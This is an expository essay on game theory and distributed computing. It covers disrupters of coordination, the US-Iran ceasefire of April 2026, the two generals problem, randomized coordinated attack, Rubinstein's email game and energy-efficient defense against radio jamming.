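A disrupter's information can also backfire. *Fomenting Conflict* (Szydlowski 2023) models a speaker who wants a war of attrition to last as long as possible and can release true evidence about which side is stronger. When one side looks so strong that the other is about to quit, the speaker starts releasing any proof of that strength bit by bit. Each moment without proof then makes the strong side look weaker, and the other side fights on. But this takes away a victory the strong side was about to win. Because both sides expect such interference, continuing the war is worth less to each of them, and they may give up earlier than if the speaker had said nothing.

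### From the games to real crises

Baliga and Sjöström apply their model to India and Pakistan. In December 2001, militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president moved troops to the Indian border from the Afghan border, where they had been putting pressure on militants. According to Kellogg Insight, there was no terrorist activity before Pakistan's army attacked at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999. Both cases fit the prediction that extremists provoke only when their own leaders are wavering. But the evidence that the leaders were wavering in 2001 and determined in 1999 comes largely from what they did afterwards, so the two cases are a weak test of the prediction.

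The game has another equilibrium, in which the extremist's messages carry no information and both leaders ignore them. The model therefore shows that words alone can start a fight between rational leaders, but not how often they will. The experiments don't show how often either. Players in Mexico City earned about 14 dollars for 75 minutes, and those on the network lost 20 cents when they failed to agree. They could try again a minute or so later with different partners, so they had nothing to avenge. Real leaders have advisers, voters and a history with each other, and they can often respond in stages instead of choosing once between peace and war.

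Perhaps the most important thing the model leaves out is doubt about who is speaking. Both leaders know that the statement comes from the extremist. After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, Indian officials did distinguish Pakistan's civilian government from the ISI. But Baliga and Sjöström note that provocateurs gain extra power when outsiders can't tell their actions from those of a country's leaders. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's account of January 1965, when American naval patrols returned to the Tonkin Gulf with orders to provoke a North Vietnamese attack. The North Vietnamese probably couldn't tell whether America's leaders had approved the patrols.

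## The first day of the ceasefire between the United States and Iran in April 2026

On the morning of 8 April 2026, seven and a half hours after Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire, someone bombed an Iranian oil refinery on Lavan Island in the Persian Gulf. No government claimed the attack, so Iran's leaders had to work out who was responsible. Iranian missiles and drones were still flying at Iran's neighbours, and it was unclear whether anyone in Tehran had ordered the launches.

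The war had begun on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel and at Gulf states allied with the United States, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges unless it reopened the strait by 8 p.m. Washington time on 7 April. Pakistan carried proposals between the United States and Iran, and they agreed to a two-week ceasefire an hour before the deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *WATCH LIVE*.

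### The first twenty hours

The table gives all times in GMT. Washington was four hours behind GMT. Kuwait was three hours ahead, Iran three and a half, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) four. The times of the attacks come from Iranian, Kuwaiti and Emirati statements in Argus Media's *Iran says Lavan refinery attacked despite ceasefire* (2026).

| GMT | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April, about 23:00 | The United States and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire |
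| Next few hours | Iranian fire continues |
| 8 April, 05:00–10:00 | Kuwait's forces deal with 28 Iranian drones, some of them aimed at oil and power sites |
| 06:30 | An airstrike hits the Lavan refinery |
| About 09:30 | The UAE's air defences respond to a missile threat |
| 12:00 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, brief reporters |
| During the day | Israel denies that the truce covers Lebanon and steps up its attacks there |
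| By 18:56 | An Iranian news agency blames the UAE for the Lavan strike |

The Iranian fire has at least three possible explanations. Some units may not have received the order to stop, Iran may have been retaliating for a strike by someone else, or the two sides may have understood the agreement differently. More than one could be true, since different crews may have fired for different reasons.

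### Orders that may not have arrived

Hegseth blamed poor communications. He said Iran would be wise to "get the carrier pigeon to their troops out in remote locations", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’*. He also said Iran's forces "can't really talk and coordinate", according to the briefing transcript published by CNN (2026). Caine said the United States had destroyed more than 2,000 command and control nodes, but did not say what counted as a node. The bombing had also killed many of those who would have passed down orders, including the chief of the general staff and the head of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs Iran's missile forces.

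The United States had therefore damaged the channel it now needed Iran to use. During the war, it benefited whenever an Iranian order failed to arrive, but once the two sides had agreed to stop, it needed Iran's ceasefire order to reach every launch crew. That order could fail to arrive even if no third party interfered.

Iran's military structure probably made this worse. Washington Examiner's *Hegseth touts ‘overwhelming victory’ in Iran as military takes backseat during ceasefire* reports that Hegseth also said Iran's decentralised forces made field commanders harder to reach. Forces that can fight without orders from the capital are harder to defeat, but they may also keep firing after their government has agreed to a ceasefire.

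Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Iran had 100 units able to shoot, that each had a 97 percent chance of hearing about the truce within a few hours, and that any unit that had not heard kept firing. The chance that all 100 would stop is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 percent. So even if every commander meant to obey, at least one unit would almost certainly keep firing. That would be weak evidence of Iran's intentions, just as a bombing gave Israelis less evidence about Palestinian leaders who were too weak to prevent it.

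The United States could not easily deliver the ceasefire order itself, because a crew cut off from its headquarters would have good reason to suspect a trick if it heard of a truce on an American broadcast. But Iran still had public channels. Its Supreme National Security Council confirmed the ceasefire, and state television read out a statement in the name of the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, telling forces to stop firing for the time being. Any crew with a working television could get that message even if no military communications nodes had survived.

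The timing partly supports this explanation. Iranian fire continued late on 7 April, before anyone bombed Lavan, and no new attacks were reported in the Gulf on 9 April. The UAE did not report another Iranian attack until 4 May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An order that spread slowly would produce this pattern, but so would a single round of retaliation.

The amount of fire is harder to attribute to a few stray crews. The UAE counted 52 missiles and drones on 8 April (17 missiles and 35 drones). Over the 40-day war, Iran fired more than 2,800 at the country, or about 70 a day. The comparison is rough because the daily rate must have varied, but it suggests that either a great many crews had missed the order or somebody was still giving orders to fire.

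Hegseth also had reasons to prefer his explanation. It made the bombing campaign look effective, and it meant the United States did not have to treat the missiles as a deliberate breach.

### Who bombed Lavan

Iran's state refining company said the refinery "was subjected to a cowardly attack by enemies" at about 10 a.m. local time. Nobody died, but the fire disabled much of the plant. A US defence official said neither the United States nor Israel had carried out the strike, according to Axios' *Iran ceasefire clouded by confusion, contradictions*. That evening Mizan, a news agency linked to Iran's judiciary, said Emirati Mirage jets had carried it out, according to Iran International's *Iran hints at UAE role in post-truce attack on Lavan Island* (2026).

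On 11 May the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the UAE was responsible. The Journal placed the strike around the time of Trump's announcement, but The New Arab's *UAE attacked Iran last month* notes that the Journal gave no exact date or time. On 29 May the Journal's *UAE Carried Out Dozens of Strikes on Iran* (Summer Said, 2026) reported that Emirati strikes began in the war's first days and continued through the day after the ceasefire was announced. The United States and Israel had coordinated with the UAE and given it intelligence. This does not contradict the American denial, which covered only who had carried out the strike.

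The UAE has never publicly acknowledged the attack. Its foreign ministry declined to comment on the first report and pointed to earlier statements asserting the country's right to respond to hostile acts, including by force, according to Ynet's *UAE secretly struck Iran*. H.A. Hellyer, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *The U.A.E. Has Been Secretly Carrying Out Attacks on Iran* (2026), noted that Abu Dhabi had not confirmed what it targeted, or even whether it struck. In July, PBS carried a report that officials had said both the UAE and Saudi Arabia attacked Iran during the war. This adds some support for the claim that the UAE struck Iran, but not for the claim that it struck Lavan.

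According to the Journal, the UAE struck some Iranian energy sites in retaliation for Iranian attacks on Emirati oil and gas facilities, and Iran fired more at the UAE than at any other country, including Israel. The UAE's campaign also seems to have begun well before the truce. In a letter to the UN Security Council, Iran accused the UAE of sending drones to bomb the islands of Lavan and Qeshm on 1 April, according to Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026*. If that is true, the refinery strike continued an existing exchange of attacks.

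None of these reports suggests that the UAE wanted to wreck the truce. Ynet, citing the Journal, reports that Saudi Arabia had complained to Washington a few days earlier that Emirati strikes made Iranian attacks on the region's energy sites more likely. The risk of provoking Iran was therefore known, but this doesn't show that the UAE wanted that result. Even so, a strike carried out in revenge can endanger a truce as much as one meant to end it.

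### Whether Iran was retaliating

Iran said its attacks on Israel and on oil facilities in the UAE, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were retaliation for American and Israeli attacks, including the strike on the Lavan refinery. The timing fits this claim for the UAE, whose air defences reported the missile threat about three hours after that strike.

The earliest drones Kuwait reported cannot have been a response to the strike on Lavan, unless one of the reported times is wrong. Iranian state television placed the attacks on Kuwait and the UAE "a few hours after" the strike, according to AFP's *Iran attacked Kuwait, UAE after strikes on its oil facilities* (2026). But the period in which Kuwait reported drones began an hour and a half before the strike, and drones are slow, so the earliest had probably been in the air for some time. They could have been a response to the last night of American bombing,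 when US forces carried out more than 800 strikes, or their crews may not have known about the truce.

It is also unclear how much Iran knew when it fired. Mizan's accusation against the UAE appeared more than nine hours after the missile alert there. Iran may already have suspected the UAE because of the raids it had alleged on 1 April, or it may simply have fired at the country it had attacked most during the war.

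Iran's explanation was as convenient as Hegseth's. A government whose crews are firing without permission may prefer to call it retaliation rather than admit it has lost control of them.

The strike's effect on the truce depended largely on whether Iran believed the American denial. If Iran believed it, the strike was little evidence that the United States would break its word, but otherwise Iran would think the United States had bombed a refinery on the first morning of the ceasefire. An anonymous official's statement to a news site was weak reassurance, because Washington would have wanted to deny the strike whether or not it was responsible.

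### What the truce covered

Some of the fighting continued because one side did not think it had agreed to stop. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced a ceasefire "everywhere including Lebanon", where Israel was fighting the Iranian-backed armed group Hezbollah. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Lebanon was not included. Hezbollah announced that it had stopped firing, but Israel intensified its attacks, and the Lebanese Red Cross counted more than 80 dead. Iran called the attacks a violation of the ceasefire.

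Vice President JD Vance called the dispute a "legitimate misunderstanding", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump holds his fire as Iran tests his patience with truce violations* (2026). He thought the Iranians had believed the truce covered Lebanon, but said the United States had never promised this. The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, cited Sharif's statement and accused Washington of breaking three conditions of Iran's ten-point plan for ending the war. Several versions of that plan were circulating. Trump had called it a workable basis for negotiation, but later said the points Iran had published differed from the ones he had received.

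They also disagreed about the strait. Trump said it would be open. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that ships would have to coordinate with the Iranian military and that their number would be limited.

A public announcement normally helps two sides to coordinate, as the father's does in the muddy children puzzle. After Sharif's statement, each government knew that the others had heard the word "Lebanon", but only the wording became common knowledge, because the United States and Israel did not accept that they had agreed to it. Each side could then keep the truce as it understood it and still see the other breaking it, even if every damaged command post in Iran had been repaired.

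This disagreement explains Israel's attacks in Lebanon better than it explains Iran's missiles. Iran gave the refinery as a reason for the missiles, and it responded to the fighting in Lebanon mainly by threatening to close the strait and then by halting ships again.

There may also have been confusion about when the truce began. One of the Journal's sources said that the Lavan strike had not troubled Washington because the ceasefire had not formally taken effect. This is hard to reconcile with Iran's account, which put the strike several hours after the agreement. The source's explanation would also excuse Iran, because if the truce had not begun by 06:30, the drones that reached Kuwait before then did not violate it either.

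### Why the truce survived its first week

American officials chose the more innocent explanations. Hegseth said that ceasefires need time to take hold, and Trump did not order new strikes on Iran. A government that wanted to resume the war could have used the same missiles as a justification. The officials would have found it harder to stay patient if the attacks had continued for several more days.

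The mediator's channel also kept working. According to Pakistani sources, Iran was about to retaliate for the attacks in Lebanon on the night of 8 April, but Pakistani diplomats persuaded it to hold back. Pakistan had also invited both sides to Islamabad for talks that weekend, which gave each of them a reason to wait.

Perhaps most importantly, neither side had to make itself vulnerable. Hegseth said US forces could restart "at a moment's notice", and the IRGC said its hand was on the trigger. In the stand-down game, a side that stands down alone loses 30, so each side needs to be at least 0.75 confident that the other will stand down too. If staying on alert reduces that loss to 5, the threshold falls to 5/15, or about 0.33, and the truce can survive a day of unexplained explosions that would have ended an agreement to disarm. But forces that stay on alert can also return to war quickly.

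The Islamabad talks ended on 12 April without an agreement, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. On 21 April, at Pakistan's request, Trump extended the ceasefire with no deadline. By then Iran's civilian leaders wanted to keep negotiating, but the IRGC's commander opposed talks while the blockade continued, according to Axios' *Trump extends Iran ceasefire, citing "fractured" Iranian government*.

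In June the two countries signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a permanent deal. In early July the United States struck Iran after attacks on tankers in the strait, and the IRGC said it had hit American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, as Al-Monitor's *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes* (2026) reports. Trump then declared the ceasefire over, though talks continued, according to CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026). The memorandum expired on 17 August without a permanent deal.

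In early December 2026 the talks were stalled and the blockade was still in force. The two sides were exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks of the war, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026) reports that Iran still wanted any interim deal to end the war in Lebanon.

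## The two generals problem when an enemy controls the messengers

The truce of April 2026 could survive a day of missing orders because neither side had to be certain what the other would do. The two generals do need that certainty, and an enemy who controls their messengers can always prevent it. But if the enemy can't read the messages, the generals can follow a randomised plan that keeps the chance of one attacking alone to at most one in a hundred, whichever messengers the enemy captures. Attacking here is like standing down in the stand-down game, since it benefits both sides if both do it but is ruinous for a side that does it alone.

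### What the proof rules out

The two generals problem seems to have first appeared in 1975, as a story about gangsters planning a big job, according to *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (Godard and Perdereau, 2021). The computer scientist Jim Gray gave it its military name in 1978.

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2026) sets out the modern version. Each general starts either ready or not ready. Both send a message in each of a fixed number of rounds, and any message may fail to arrive. At the end, each general attacks or holds back. They want a plan that always leads them to the same decision. If every message arrives, they should attack when both are ready and hold back when neither is.

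No such plan exists. The proof supposes that there is one and changes the night a little at a time:

1. Both generals are ready and every message arrives, so both attack.
2. Take a message from the last round in which anything arrived, and suppose the enemy captures its messenger. The recipient may notice, but the sender can't, because nothing the recipient sends afterwards gets through. The sender still attacks. Since the plan guarantees agreement, so does the recipient.
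3. Repeat this until no messages arrive at all. Both generals still attack.
4. Now suppose General B was never ready. General A has heard nothing, so A still attacks, and B must do the same. Then suppose A was not ready either. B can't tell, so both still attack.
5. Put the messages back one at a time, using the same reasoning as in step 2.

The night now has two unready generals, perfect communication and an attack, which the plan was supposed to prevent.

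The proof rules out guaranteed agreement by a deadline when any message may go missing and the decision has to depend on whether the generals are ready. Generals who will attack regardless don't need messages. Replacing the fixed deadline with a promise to decide eventually doesn't help, because Aspnes shows that the two requirements are equivalent here. The generals can make progress if they know something about which messages the enemy can stop, or if they accept a small risk of disagreeing.

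### Which patterns of loss still permit agreement

A message adversary is the set of message-loss patterns that an algorithm must withstand. In 2011, Godard and Fevat asked for which of these sets the generals can solve the problem, and Godard and Perdereau proved the answer again by a different method. Their generals, White and Black, each send one messenger a day. They must agree on whether to attack, and if both start with the same preference, they must follow it.

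| What the enemy can do | Can the generals agree? |
|---|---|
| Capture nobody | Yes, in one day |
| Capture only White's messengers, as both generals know | Yes, in one day |
| Capture only Black's messengers, as both generals know | Yes, in one day |
| Capture one side's messengers, and every later one after the first capture, but neither general knows which side | Yes, in two days |
| Capture any of one side's messengers, but neither general knows which side | Yes, in two days |
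| Capture at most one messenger a day, from either side | No |
| Capture any messenger | No |

If only White's messengers are at risk, both generals can do what Black prefers. If the enemy has infiltrated one army but neither general knows which, one plan that works is for each general to send their preference on the first day. If White's message arrives, Black adopts White's preference. If it doesn't, Black knows that White's army is the infiltrated one and that Black's own messengers are safe. Black then keeps to Black's own preference and tells White so on the second day.

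White follows Black's preference only if Black reports on the second day that White's first message did not arrive. Otherwise White keeps to its own preference, even if no messenger comes. Silence on the second day means that the enemy is capturing Black's messengers, so White's first message must have arrived.

That plan fails against an enemy who can capture one messenger a day from either side. The enemy takes White's messenger on the first day and Black's on the second, and White mistakes the silence for good news. Every other plan fails too. On any day either both messages arrive, or only White's, or only Black's, so there are 3 to the power of r possible patterns over r days. Godard and Perdereau arrange these in a line so that, for each pair of neighbours, one general sees exactly the same thing in both patterns. With one day the line is short:

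- Only White's message arrives.
- Both messages arrive. Black can't tell this from the pattern above.
- Only Black's message arrives. White can't tell this from the pattern above.

At one end of the line, White never hears anything. For all White knows, Black shares White's preference, so White must follow that preference, and Black must follow it too. At the other end, both must follow Black's preference. If the two preferences differ, the decision has to change somewhere along the line. One general can't tell the cases on either side of that change apart and makes the same choice in both, so the generals disagree in one of them.

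Both of these enemies can capture half of all the messengers, but only the one who can switch between the armies, rather than being confined to one, prevents agreement. The number of missing messages is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a disrupter is.

Even a small limit on the enemy can make agreement possible. Suppose at least one message arrives every day, and the generals know that the enemy will never capture White's messenger on the first day, Black's on the second and nobody from then on. Ruling out this one endless pattern is enough for them to agree. The generals keep comparing what happens with that pattern, and both can decide safely once the difference is large enough. But they can't know in advance how long that will take, because the enemy can follow the pattern for any number of days before departing from it. Two armies that plan to act at dawn need a limit that takes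 effect before dawn. Real disrupters have limits of this kind, such as the power of their transmitters.

### A random key and a rising level

Varghese and Lynch (1992), in *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols*, let the enemy stop any messages it likes and accept a small risk that one general attacks alone. Their algorithm runs for r rounds. With two generals it works like this:

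1. Before the first round, General A secretly picks a whole number from 1 to r, with every number equally likely. This number is the key, and A attaches it to every message. B passes it back once B has it.
2. Each general has an information level, which starts at 0. In every round each general sends everything they know, including their level. A general who hears that the other has reached level m moves up to m + 1, unless they are already that high.
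3. After round r, a general attacks only if they know the key, know that both are ready, and have a level at least as high as the key.

The level measures the nested knowledge that the generals were trying to build with confirmations. At level 1, a general knows whether both are ready. At level 2, the general knows that both generals know this, and so on. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) prove in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that the match between level and nested knowledge is exact at every level. The generals can't have infinitely many layers of knowledge, so in effect they choose at random how many will be enough.

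The two levels can never differ by more than one. Either general can reach level 40 only by hearing that the other has reached 39. Levels never fall, so the other is still at 39 or above.

If the two levels are equal, the generals make the same decision. If they are 39 and 40, the generals disagree only when the key is 40. With a lower key both attack, and with a higher one neither does. The levels depend only on which messages the enemy stops, and it has to choose them without knowing the key. So whatever the enemy does, the chance that one general attacks alone is at most 1/r.

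Suppose both generals are ready and the exchange lasts 100 rounds.

| What the enemy stops | Final levels of A and B | Both attack | One attacks alone | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 and 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Only A's message in round 40 | 100 and 99 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Everything after round 40 | 40 and 40 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| A's message in round 40 and everything after it | 40 and 39 | 39% | 1% | 60% |
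| Everything | 0 and 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the enemy cuts off every message after round 40, both generals end at level 40. They both attack if the key is 40 or less, and both hold back if it is higher. The enemy has a chance of making one attack alone only if it stops one general's message in some round while letting the other's through.

Capturing a single messenger has little effect on the levels the generals reach. After A's message fails in round 40, the generals take turns moving up two levels at a time and finish at levels 100 and 99. In the dawn stand-down, by contrast, a disrupter could make B stand down alone by stopping only the confirmation.

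The algorithm protects against an enemy who wants one general to act alone. An enemy who only wants the war to continue can still succeed by stopping every message, because the algorithm doesn't guarantee that the generals will be able to act.

### The price of a smaller risk

No other algorithm can do better. Suppose e is the risk that one general attacks alone, in the worst case over everything the enemy might do. A general must never attack when the other isn't ready, so a general at level 0, who has heard nothing, can't attack. A general at level 1 can't rule out that the other is still at level 0 and certain to hold back, so the probability of attacking at level 1 can't exceed e without the risk of attacking alone exceeding e too. The limit rises by e with each level, to 2e at level 2 and r × e at level r, the highest level possible in r rounds.

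This ceiling applies to any algorithm, because the levels only describe which messages arrived. It forces a choice between safety and action:

- If the generals want to be sure of attacking when every message arrives, r × e must be at least 1, so the risk can't be lower than 1/r.
- If they want a risk of one in a thousand but have time for only 100 rounds, they can draw the key from 1 to 1,000. Even on a night when the enemy does nothing, they will then attack only one time in ten.

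Varghese and Lynch had proved a slightly lower limit, 1/(r + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed the gap 34 years later.

Repetition works much better against random loss than against an enemy who chooses which messages to stop. When messages were lost at random, three copies were enough to cut the risk of losing all of them to one in a thousand. Against the enemy, the generals need a thousand rounds of messages to make the risk of one attacking alone that small while still being sure that both attack when nobody interferes.

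The lower limit is this high largely because the enemy can stop both messages in the same round. If at least one message arrives in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove a smaller limit, a constant divided by 3 to the power of r. They don't give an algorithm that reaches this limit, and they note that Varghese and Lynch's algorithm may no longer be the best one.

### Why the key must stay secret

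All of these figures assume that the enemy can't read the key. If it can, and the key is 40, the enemy can let every message through for 39 rounds, which brings both generals to level 39. In round 40 it delivers B's message and stops A's, then stops everything after that. A reaches level 40 and attacks, while B stays at level 39 and holds back. The chance that one general attacks alone rises from 1 percent to 100 percent, and the enemy can choose which one. The same method works for any key. A's first message carries the key, so an enemy who opens it knows from the start which round to wait for.

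Partial knowledge of the key also helps the enemy. If a leak narrows the key to ten numbers, the enemy can aim at one of them and succeed one time in ten.

According to Aspnes, the algorithm can withstand an enemy who sees where messages are going but not what they contain. Encryption may hide the contents, but Germany wrongly believed its code was secure in 1917. Encryption also doesn't help against an officer on A's staff who sees the number before A encrypts it. If the generals can meet before the crisis, they can agree on the key in person and never have to send it.

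The algorithm also assumes that messages can go missing but never change. A forged message claiming that A had reached level 90 would send B far ahead of A, and the levels would no longer stay within one of each other. If messages carried signatures that nobody could forge, a general could discard any message with an invalid signature, and tampering would do no more harm than blocking.

### Whether a general would follow the algorithm

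Computer scientists usually assume that the generals will follow the algorithm. Halpern explains that they treat the generals as one team playing against nature, and that a system's designer gives each program its instructions. A general who weighs the odds at the last moment might not follow the instructions.

Suppose the payoffs are those of the stand-down game: 10 for attacking together, -30 for attacking alone and 0 for holding back. After 100 rounds, A is at level 40, the key is 40, and A has heard nothing since round 40. The algorithm requires A to attack. If any of A's messages from round 40 onwards reached B, B is at level 40 or above and will also attack. If none did, B is still at 39 and will hold back. If A thinks these two cases are equally likely, attacking has an expected payoff of -10, so A holds back.

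If generals hold back when their level equals the key, a general one level above the key has to worry that the other is exactly at the key, and so holds back too. The same reasoning then applies one level higher. Holding back can spread all the way to the top level if, at every level, each general sees more than a one-in-four chance that the other is one level behind.

Yet both generals would gladly have committed to the algorithm before A picked the key. If the enemy leaves them at levels 40 and 39, following it is worth 3.6 on average to A (0.39 × 10 - 0.01 × 30) and 3.9 to B. The problem arises only because they can reconsider once they know the key and their own level. An AI agent that recalculates its expected payoff before acting can also reconsider, unlike a simple program that just runs the algorithm.

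One remedy is for each general to leave the exchange to a sealed program that hides the key and the number of messages that arrived, and at the end displays only "attack" or "hold". If a general expects their level to be 40 on average, the program will display "attack" about 40 times in 100. It will display "attack" while the other general's program displays "hold" at most one time in 100. A general who sees "attack" can therefore be at least 39/40, or 0.975, confident that the other sees it too. That is well above the threshold of 0.75, so obeying is in the general's interest.

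### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein had already shown how self-interested players can decide against cooperating even when there is no enemy. Two players want to coordinate, but only one learns which of two situations they are in. Their computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until a message is lost.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives an example with two players, Lizzi and Joanna. Conditions are bad with probability 0.51 and good with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi learns which. Each player chooses a safe action or a risky one. In good conditions, each player gets 2 if both take the risky action, but a player who takes it alone loses 4. The safe action gives 0. In bad conditions, both do best with the safe action. In good conditions, a player should therefore take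 the risk only if she believes the probability that the other will too is at least 4/6, or about 0.67.

If conditions are good, Lizzi's computer sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of going missing. When the exchange stops, each player sees how many messages their own computer sent.

- If Joanna's computer sent nothing, no message reached her. Conditions are probably bad, so she plays safe.
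- If Lizzi's computer sent one message and got no reply, either her message went missing or Joanna's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, because the confirmation could go missing only if the message had arrived. Lizzi is therefore less than half sure that Joanna heard from her, and she plays safe.
- If Joanna's computer sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, she is less than half sure that it reached Lizzi. She has just worked out that Lizzi plays safe if it didn't, so Joanna plays safe too.

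The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. After a thousand confirmations, Lizzi and Joanna have many layers of knowledge about each other's knowledge, but they still play safe. Making the network more reliable doesn't help. If one message in a million goes missing, the computers will exchange about a million messages on average, and the players will ignore them all. Only a perfect network would change the outcome, because good conditions would then be common knowledge.

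This is why a general whose level equals the key is in an uncomfortable position. A general who stops hearing from the other side and thinks messages go missing by chance should always suspect that their own last message failed.

The unravelling occurs only when the loss from acting alone is greater than the gain from acting together, which puts the threshold belief at about a half or more. The dawn commander who waited for a confirmation that never came had a confidence of about 0.47, which was too low for the stand-down game. It would have been enough in the version of the April truce where both sides stayed on alert, because that lowered the threshold to 0.33.

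### Ways out of the unravelling

Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical in his abstract, and few people would expect two real officers to ignore a thousand confirmations. Economists have suggested several ways to resolve the paradox.

The players can limit the number of confirmations. Suppose they agree to end the exchange after a fixed number of messages and to act only if all of them arrive. As with the single dawn message, whoever sends the last one doesn't wait for a reply, so silence afterwards no longer suggests that a message was lost. But each added confirmation makes coordination less likely. If each message has a 0.9 chance of arriving, the players will act together 90 percent of the time with one message, 81 percent with two and only 35 percent with ten.

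More generally, the number of levels of knowledge the players have about each other's knowledge matters less than how confident they are at each level. Economists call something a common p-belief when everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone else does, and so on. After a single message with no reply expected, both players can reach common p-belief with p at 0.9. In Rubinstein's game they can't reach it even with p a little above a half, however many messages they exchange.

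A mediator can help by telling both sides at once. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces Rubinstein's asymmetric exchange with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players can then take the risky action if the chance of a message failing is low enough for the game's payoffs. In the stand-down game, a side that hears from the mediator should stand down if the mediator's message to the other side has at least a 0.75 chance of arriving.

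Another reply is that nobody reasons like Lizzi and Joanna. The argument against acting after a thousand confirmations has about two thousand steps, each resting on the one before. Some economists have modelled players who carry out only a few. A player who stops reasoning after ten steps will play safe when the exchange ends early but has no reason to do so after fifty confirmations. The players will coordinate only if each also expects the other to stop early. Two AI agents able to carry the argument to its end might therefore coordinate less well than two officers who stop after a few steps.

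Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the paradox still arises when messages are timed more realistically, so it isn't merely a result of the odd way the computers behave. It also arises with more than two players who hold public meetings, as long as they never all meet together. It may even arise when the players can choose whether to send messages.

These replies mostly deal with messages that go missing by chance. A disrupter who knows that the exchange ends after two messages will stop the second, and one who knows about the mediator will stop the message to one side. Varghese and Lynch's random key removes that weakness by hiding which message is decisive, but it works only if the generals act on the result.

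## What it costs to jam a radio link and what it costs to get through

In the two generals problem, the enemy uses no resources to capture messengers. A radio jammer uses energy for as long as it transmits, and a battery eventually runs out. Two parties who can't stop the jamming may be able to outlast it if they use less energy to get a message through than the jammer uses to block it. *A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense* (King, Pettie and colleagues, 2018; preliminary version 2011) describes an algorithm that achieves this. The algorithm's advantage grows the longer the jamming goes on.

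### Paying by the slot

Alice wants to send Bob one short message, and a jammer, Carol, wants to stop her. The model divides time into slots. Sending, listening and jamming each use one unit of energy per slot, and sleeping uses none. This roughly matches how small radios behave. One common sensor device draws 38 milliwatts when sending, 35 when listening and 0.015 when asleep. T is the total energy Carol uses, which Alice and Bob don't know in advance.

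Resource-competitive analysis judges an algorithm by how the highest energy use of any honest device grows with T, the attacker's total energy use. It counts separately the energy that devices use when nobody jams, which should be small. If the honest devices' energy use grows more slowly than T, a long enough attack will drain the attacker first.

Repeating a message until it gets through can take more energy than jamming it. Suppose Alice sends in every second slot, and Bob uses the slots in between to ask for a repeat until he has the message. If Carol jams T of Alice's transmissions in a row, Alice and Bob are each active in 2T + 2 slots. That is more than twice as many as Carol, so with equal batteries they run out first.

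### Random sending and listening

In King and colleagues' protocol, Alice and Bob sleep most of the time and wake at random. For example, in each slot of a 10,000-slot sending phase, Alice might send with probability 0.02 and Bob might independently listen with probability 0.02. Each would be active in about 200 slots, and Alice would send while Bob was listening in about four (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02).

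If Carol jams half the slots, about two of those four meetings survive on average, and the chance that none does is about 13.5 percent. She has to jam more than 5,000 slots to block the message reliably, while Alice and Bob each use about 200. Knowing what they did in earlier slots doesn't help her, because their choices in each slot don't depend on earlier ones.

If the message doesn't get through, Alice and Bob try again in a longer round. If all rounds were the same length, Carol would use about 25 times as much energy as Alice in every round she blocked. In the simplest version, each sending phase has four times as many slots as the last, but Alice and Bob are active in only twice as many. The energy Carol uses to block a round therefore rises from 25 times Alice's to 50 times and then 100.

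### Why Bob's request has to be expensive

Alice needs to know when to stop. After each sending phase, Bob transmits a request for another round if he still doesn't have the message, and otherwise stays silent. Alice continues if she hears a request or noise, and stops if she hears silence.

Carol can add noise to the channel but can't remove Bob's signal from it, so Alice can treat silence as a confirmation that Carol can't forge. In the two generals problem, by contrast, the enemy creates silence whenever it captures a messenger. The model assumes that Bob's radio still works, since a bombed command post would also be silent.

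Carol can still forge a request. Suppose Bob has the message and has gone quiet. If a request takes one slot, a false one costs Carol 1 and makes Alice go through another long round. If the first of these rounds costs Alice 200 and the cost doubles each time, ten forgeries cost Carol 10 and Alice more than 200,000. Signing Bob's requests wouldn't solve this, because Carol could make noise instead, and Alice would have to assume it was hiding a genuine request.

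The remedy is to make Bob transmit in every slot of a long request phase, which King and colleagues compare to a down payment. Alice listens to only about four slots, chosen at random. If Carol has filled no more than half the phase, Alice has at least an 86 percent chance of hearing silence at least once and stopping.

### Where the golden ratio comes from

A longer request phase deters forgery better, but Bob pays more for it when his request is genuine. To find the right length, suppose that in round i Alice's cost is about 2^(ai), Bob's is about 2^(bi), and the sending phase lasts 2^(ci) slots. Alice and Bob will coincide often enough if a + b = c. Carol then has two ways to attack:

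- She can jam the sending phase. This costs her about 2^(ci) and costs Bob 2^(bi), so Bob's cost grows as T^(b/c).
- She can forge Bob's request. This costs her about 2^(bi) and costs Alice 2^(ai), so Alice's cost grows as T^(a/b).

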